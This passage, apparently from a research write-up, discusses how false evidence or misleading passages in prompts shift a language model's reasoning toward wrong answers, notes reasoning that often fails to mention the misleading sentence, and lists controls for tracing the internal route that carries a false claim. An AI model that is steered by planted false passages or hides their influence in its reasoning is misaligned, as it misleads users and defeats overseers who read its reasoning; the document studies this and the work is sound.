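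With false evidence, the probability of the wrong option typically reached 50% about a third of the way through the reasoning, compared with 72% of the way through with a bare assertion. False evidence therefore seems to change the reasoning earlier, which a test that scores only the token after the prompt could easily miss.

The timing of the misleading sentence's influence is less certain than the influence. Reasoning tends to favor its final answer more strongly near the end, even without a misleading sentence. Linzmayer and Elhadad had no matching set of clean reasoning texts for comparison, and they acknowledge that this tendency may explain part of the rise after an assertion. The 40 cases are also unusual. Across the three models, the reasoning did not mention the misleading sentence only 2–19% of the time, and the researchers kept only questions on which that sentence had raised the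 chance of the wrong answer by more than 20 points.

Transplanting reasoning can show that influence passed through the text, but not which heads were responsible. To find them, an experimenter would have to alter the heads while the model is reasoning, let it write a new text, and transplant that text into the clean prompt. The experimenter would need to sample many new texts, because one different word near the start can change the rest of the reasoning for reasons unrelated to the passage.

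### Controls for a convincing result

Suppose a researcher wants to show that a particular route carries a false claim from a passage to the answer. One prompt contains a gold passage that places the invented Varn archive in Lisbon and a misleading passage that places it in Oslo. A convincing experiment would include these steps:

1. **Vary both passages.** Run all four combinations in which each passage is either present or replaced by an unrelated real passage of the same length. This measures the misleading passage's influence with and without the gold passage.
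2. **Keep all the questions.** Include those on which the misleading passage failed to change the answer, and test the route on questions that played no part in finding it.
3. **Check the machinery.** Replay the original route and compare the margins as well as the answers. Any difference sets a lower limit on the effects that the experiment can reliably detect.
4. **Cut the route, then replace its content.** For the replacement, use a donor prompt that is identical except that the misleading passage says Porto. The answer should move towards Porto and not towards other wrong cities.
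5. **Use a matched sham.** Alter another route in the same layers that receives a similar amount of attention. Also apply the main intervention to questions that don't need either passage, to check for general damage.
6. **Change the replacement.** Repeat the test with at least two fillers or donors. If the sign of the result changes, the replacement is part of the cause.
7. **Measure direct and total effects.** Hold later components fixed in one run and let them respond in another, then test likely substitutes together.
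8. **Let the model reason again.** If it writes before it answers, keep the intervention active throughout and generate new reasoning.

Suppose the Porto donor moves the answer towards Porto on new questions, while the sham and the unrelated questions show almost no change. The researcher could then reasonably conclude that the route can carry the false claim. To measure how much of the passage's influence uses that route, they would also need to compare the total effect of removing the passage with the effect that remains when the route is blocked.
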